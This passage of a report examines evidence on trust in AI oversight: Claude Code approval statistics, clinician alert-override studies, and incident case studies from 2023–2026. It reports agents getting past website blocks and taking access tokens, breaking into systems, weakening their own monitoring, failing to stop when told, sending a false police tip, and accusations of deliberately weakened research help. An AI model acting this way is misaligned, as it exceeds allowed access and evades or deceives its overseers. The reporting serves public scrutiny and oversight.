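Surveys are better evidence of what people consider legitimate. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that 81% of people in the Quinnipiac poll would want a human doctor involved in their care even if an AI system had proved more reliable. Some may doubt that the AI would be more reliable, or may want someone who can answer their questions and take responsibility. These wishes would still be reasonable if an experiment showed that the doctor added nothing to accuracy, and many patients would probably object if a hospital removed the doctor because of that result.

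## Evidence from deployed systems and from incidents

Unlike participants in most experiments, people who use an AI system at work have something to lose when it fails and may have months to learn how it behaves. But their explanations, logs and stop buttons are not randomly assigned, so it is harder to tell what caused their trust.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including interactions in Claude Code, a coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. Users can choose to approve all actions automatically, and can interrupt the agent while it works.

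| | New users | Users with long experience |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted | about 5% | about 9% |

Experienced users, with around 750 sessions, gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often. An interruption is not always a sign of distrust. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt, whereas users who have turned approvals off can only step in by interrupting.

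The two rates don't settle whether people oversee the agent more or less as they gain experience. Suppose that users with approvals on refuse something in a share *r* of their turns, that these are never the turns they interrupt, and that the percentages for sessions also hold for turns. New users then intervene in

0.8*r* + 5%

of turns, and experienced users in 0.6*r* + 9%. The two are equal when *r* is 20%. The newsletter Resilient Cyber gives an overall approval rate of 93%. If users refused the other 7% of requests independently of one another, *r* would be about 20% with three requests per turn. With two requests per turn, experienced users would intervene slightly more than new ones, and with five they would intervene slightly less.

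Neither rate measures appropriate reliance. An interruption may prevent a disaster or only add a detail the user has just remembered. The figures also leave out errors that nobody noticed, and in the laboratory study of programmers, most hidden errors went unnoticed.

Anthropic interprets the change as a "steady accumulation of trust", partly because the longest turns lengthened smoothly, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each release. It reports that the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. Those figures describe only the longest one in a thousand turns, and the typical turn lasted less than a minute. Anthropic acknowledges that some users may just have been adjusting the settings to suit themselves, and The Decoder adds that people may have set more ambitious tasks while the product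 kept improving.

The approval figures also compare different people. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out in February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These users probably differed from the average newcomer from the start, and many people who distrusted the agent will have given up long before. Following the same users from their first session to their 750th would remove most of this problem.

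Since everyone could interrupt the agent, we can't tell from the records whether being able to interrupt made people more willing to delegate. The records do fit Lee and See's account of trust growing through use. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that the agent paused to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. Part of the oversight therefore depended on the agent recognising when it was unsure, so that part would miss errors the agent made confidently.

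### Doctors and caseworkers

Hospitals have long recorded whether doctors follow a computer's advice, though most of the older systems used fixed rules rather than machine learning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug warnings. Rates like these could mean that doctors ignore good advice or that the software produces many useless warnings.

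In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Karen Nanji and colleagues examined how often doctors overrode automated medication alerts and whether the overrides were appropriate. Doctors overrode 77% of warnings about allergies and 78% of recommendations about patients with poor kidney function. The researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. A hospital that tracked only override rates would have missed this difference.

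Field studies seldom measure how often clinicians open an explanation. Myura Nagendran and colleagues measured something similar in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (2024), which tracked where 19 intensive care doctors looked while deciding on prescriptions. The study took place in a hospital's simulation suite, without real patients. The doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, so they evidently noticed a problem, but they looked no longer at the explanations beside them. There was no relation between how useful the doctors said the explanations were and how much they looked at them.

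Radiologists in one American hospital used opaque AI advice under some conditions. Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina studied three of its departments for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly took the AI's results into account in their final judgements. Unlike the radiologists in the other two departments, they had found ways to question a result and relate it to what they saw themselves. An explanation might help with such questioning, but the lung cancer radiologists managed it without seeing how the AI worked.

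"The Human Body is a Black Box" (2020), by Mark Sendak and colleagues, describes a deep learning system that warns staff at Duke University's hospital of sepsis. The team attributes the system's acceptance to working closely with the staff, respecting their discretion and acting on their feedback, and gives little credit to explaining the model. This supports the institutional view of trust, but the team was describing its own project and did not test explanations instead at a second hospital.

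The field study closest to Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust relied on a software fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect see a risk score for each family. For a time, the software calculated some of the scores from wrong data. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the wrong scores with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The score came without an explanation of how the model had reached it, but staff could check it against the caller's report and the family's records, as the law students could compare an AI's argument with the text in front of them.

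### What a list of incidents leaves out

The cases below show how logs and stop controls perform when something goes wrong, but they are poor evidence of how often that happens. Each case became public because of a failure, and reports of agents that stopped correctly are rarely published.

The selection of published incidents is also biased against companies that keep good logs. Suppose that agents at each of two companies take ten harmful actions. One company keeps complete logs and publishes the eight it finds, while the other keeps poor logs and publishes the two it finds. Anyone who judges by the number of published incidents will conclude that the first company's agents are four times as dangerous.

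Criticism from officials does not measure public trust either. A minister may be angry about an incident most voters have never heard of, and has political reasons to sound angry.

### The Cruise crash of 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about six metres.

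The car was able to stop and did, but it did not remain in a safe state, which is also part of interruptibility. Exponent, a consultancy Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car had mistaken the crash for a side impact, and that its software then rated pulling over as safer than staying put. Traceability worked, because the car had recorded the dragging and Cruise employees knew about it by the next morning.

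Cruise and California's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed about how much of the recording Cruise had shown. The department said that the video Cruise showed it on 3 October ended before the dragging, and that it learned about the rest from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, also hired by Cruise, concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play all of it to regulators, but that a poor internet connection might have kept officials from seeing it properly. It also found that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. The department received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

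The suspension order cited both the safety of the cars and the misrepresentation, so we can't tell whether the driving failure alone would have led to a suspension. The later consequences are easier to attribute. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software because of the driving failure. It also paid $1.5 million to a federal safety agency, and another $500,000 to resolve a criminal case, over reports that had left out the dragging.

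The regulator stopped relying on Cruise's assurances and took the company's cars off the road, which shows that it had lost trust in Cruise. There is little sign of a similar change among the public. In the annual survey by AAA, the American motoring association, 68% of drivers were afraid of fully self-driving vehicles in early 2023, and 66% in early 2024. However, a national survey could miss a change in San Francisco, and many of those who heard about the crash had little trust to lose, since two-thirds of drivers were already afraid.

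### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine in Australia in an internal test. A statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer, blocked access to some of the information, and the agent found a way around the blocks. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* adds that the agent wrote files to an internal server, and that neither their contents nor the method of entry is public.

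OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, during a review of its agents' past behaviour, so it must have kept records good enough to find an action almost eight weeks old. The review came too late for anyone to stop the agent. The portal's owners had not noticed the breach either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation will also examine why they missed it.

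People can use a stop control only when they know there is something to stop. In July, another OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that the attack lasted for days and that OpenAI noticed it only well after others had contained it. OpenAI has also disclosed that some of its agents weakened the company's monitoring of them.

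OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach on 10 September, 30 days after discovering it. The company attributes the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Checking first is reasonable, since a false alarm would waste the government's time. But OpenAI emailed its notice to a public mailbox that researchers use to report security flaws, and TechRadar reports that the notice took another five days to reach the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency.

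Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay and the mailbox. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the incident unacceptable but its impact relatively minor. The government set up a taskforce, which will consider whether the agent's actions broke the law. These reactions suggest that officials lost confidence in OpenAI's reporting. The coverage includes no measure of Australians' trust in AI before and after the news, and many may have been more worried about Medicare's security than about OpenAI.

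The delay followed an earlier dispute about disclosure. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune earlier that month that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters wrote about it. A company that has logs can still decide who learns what is in them, unless outsiders can examine them, as Knowles and Richards propose.

### Anthropic's October report

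On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In most cases, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, a model worked around a restriction when it could have stopped. One ran commands through a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. Another took access tokens from a local government's property map and used them to reach public data that normally costs money.

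Some of the failures were failures to stop. In one test, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but the model submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. The instruction relied on the model recognising the last step, which it couldn't do on an unfamiliar website. A separate program that blocked all submissions would not have relied on this. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is a cruder precaution.

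The same model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police while working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not cover forms. The transcript showed what the model had sent but did not establish why. Anthropic concluded from it that the model was probably producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone, but added that this view might change with more analysis.

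The police received the tip on 18 July and their system marked it as spam, so no detective wasted time on it. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that the company told them in the week of 9 October. The whole delay was about as long as in the Medicare case, but it came about differently:

| | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Police tip (Anthropic) |
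|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 18 June | 18 July |
| The company found out | 11 August, after 54 days | 28 September, after 72 days |
| The company told those affected | 10 September, 30 days later | 5–9 October, 7 to 11 days later |
| Whole delay | 84 days | 79 to 83 days |

Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to find its incident but reported it much faster once found. A stricter duty to notify would have shortened OpenAI's delay considerably but Anthropic's very little. To shorten its delay, Anthropic would have needed a person or program to read the logs sooner. The police called the delay in "detecting and reporting" unacceptable, without separating the two. The distinction probably matters less to the person whose website or case file is involved than to an engineer.

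The White House responded by requiring AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents. This suggests that officials no longer wanted to leave that decision to the companies, although they may have planned the rule anyway. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and withheld most of the organisations' names, at the request of some of them. Withholding the names may be the right way to protect the organisations' systems, but it prevents outsiders from checking Anthropic's description.

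### Anthropic's reputation in November 2026

*One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes an Anthropic customer, the engineer Pietro Schirano, who accused Claude models of trying to sabotage machine learning research. Schirano said that Claude would admit to a mistake without explaining it, and he built a tool that sends machine learning research to other models. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research while a model is in use, but that it had limited some research skills when training its latest model, Claude Fable 5.2.

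Both could be describing the same behaviour. A user who gets bad code can't tell whether the model lacks the skill, is being too cautious, or is holding back on purpose, and the model's own explanation wouldn't be reliable evidence. An auditor with access to the training records might be able to tell. Schirano decided to send the work elsewhere, which is at least an observable loss of reliance, though by only one customer.

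On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organiser, the Center for AI Safety, also objected to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally. In this report's terms, the critics accuse Anthropic of offering reassurance in place of trustworthiness.

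Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment for *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The next day, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, chief executive Dario Amodei said that an obsession with safety had been part of the company from the start. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), a spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wants to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

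We can't settle this from either side's statements. Spence's model suggests that outsiders could learn more from a promise to pause even if competitors carry on than from a speech about safety, because the promise could be very expensive to keep. But they would need to see whether the company kept it. When Anthropic dropped the promise, outsiders lost that information. This doesn't prove that Anthropic became less careful, since a company might reasonably think that pausing alone would leave the field to less careful rivals.

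Anthropic still has an institutional safeguard, a trust that can appoint four of its seven directors. NPR points out that the seven founders, acting together, could dissolve the trust with the support of a majority of voting shareholders. Outsiders will not know whether the trust would delay a profitable but risky model unless such a case arises.

The number of signatures is hard to interpret. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel Prize and Turing Award winners. But the signatories are self-selected, and according to *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026), the wording is so vague that people with opposite aims could sign it. Guillaume Verdon, who wants faster AI development, is mainly worried that Anthropic will impose safety rules on everyone else. On the other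 hand, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, says several safety groups agreed with the statement but feared for their funding if they signed.

Investors seemed unmoved at first. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the day after the statement, and Nolan puts its market value at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and closer to $1 trillion nine days later. Neither the fundraising nor the market value measures trust in the company's safety. Someone who thinks Anthropic is reckless may still buy its shares, because recklessness can be profitable for a while. Anthropic could learn more about its users' trust by checking whether they auto-approved fewer of Claude Code's actions in the weeks after the statement than in the weeks before.
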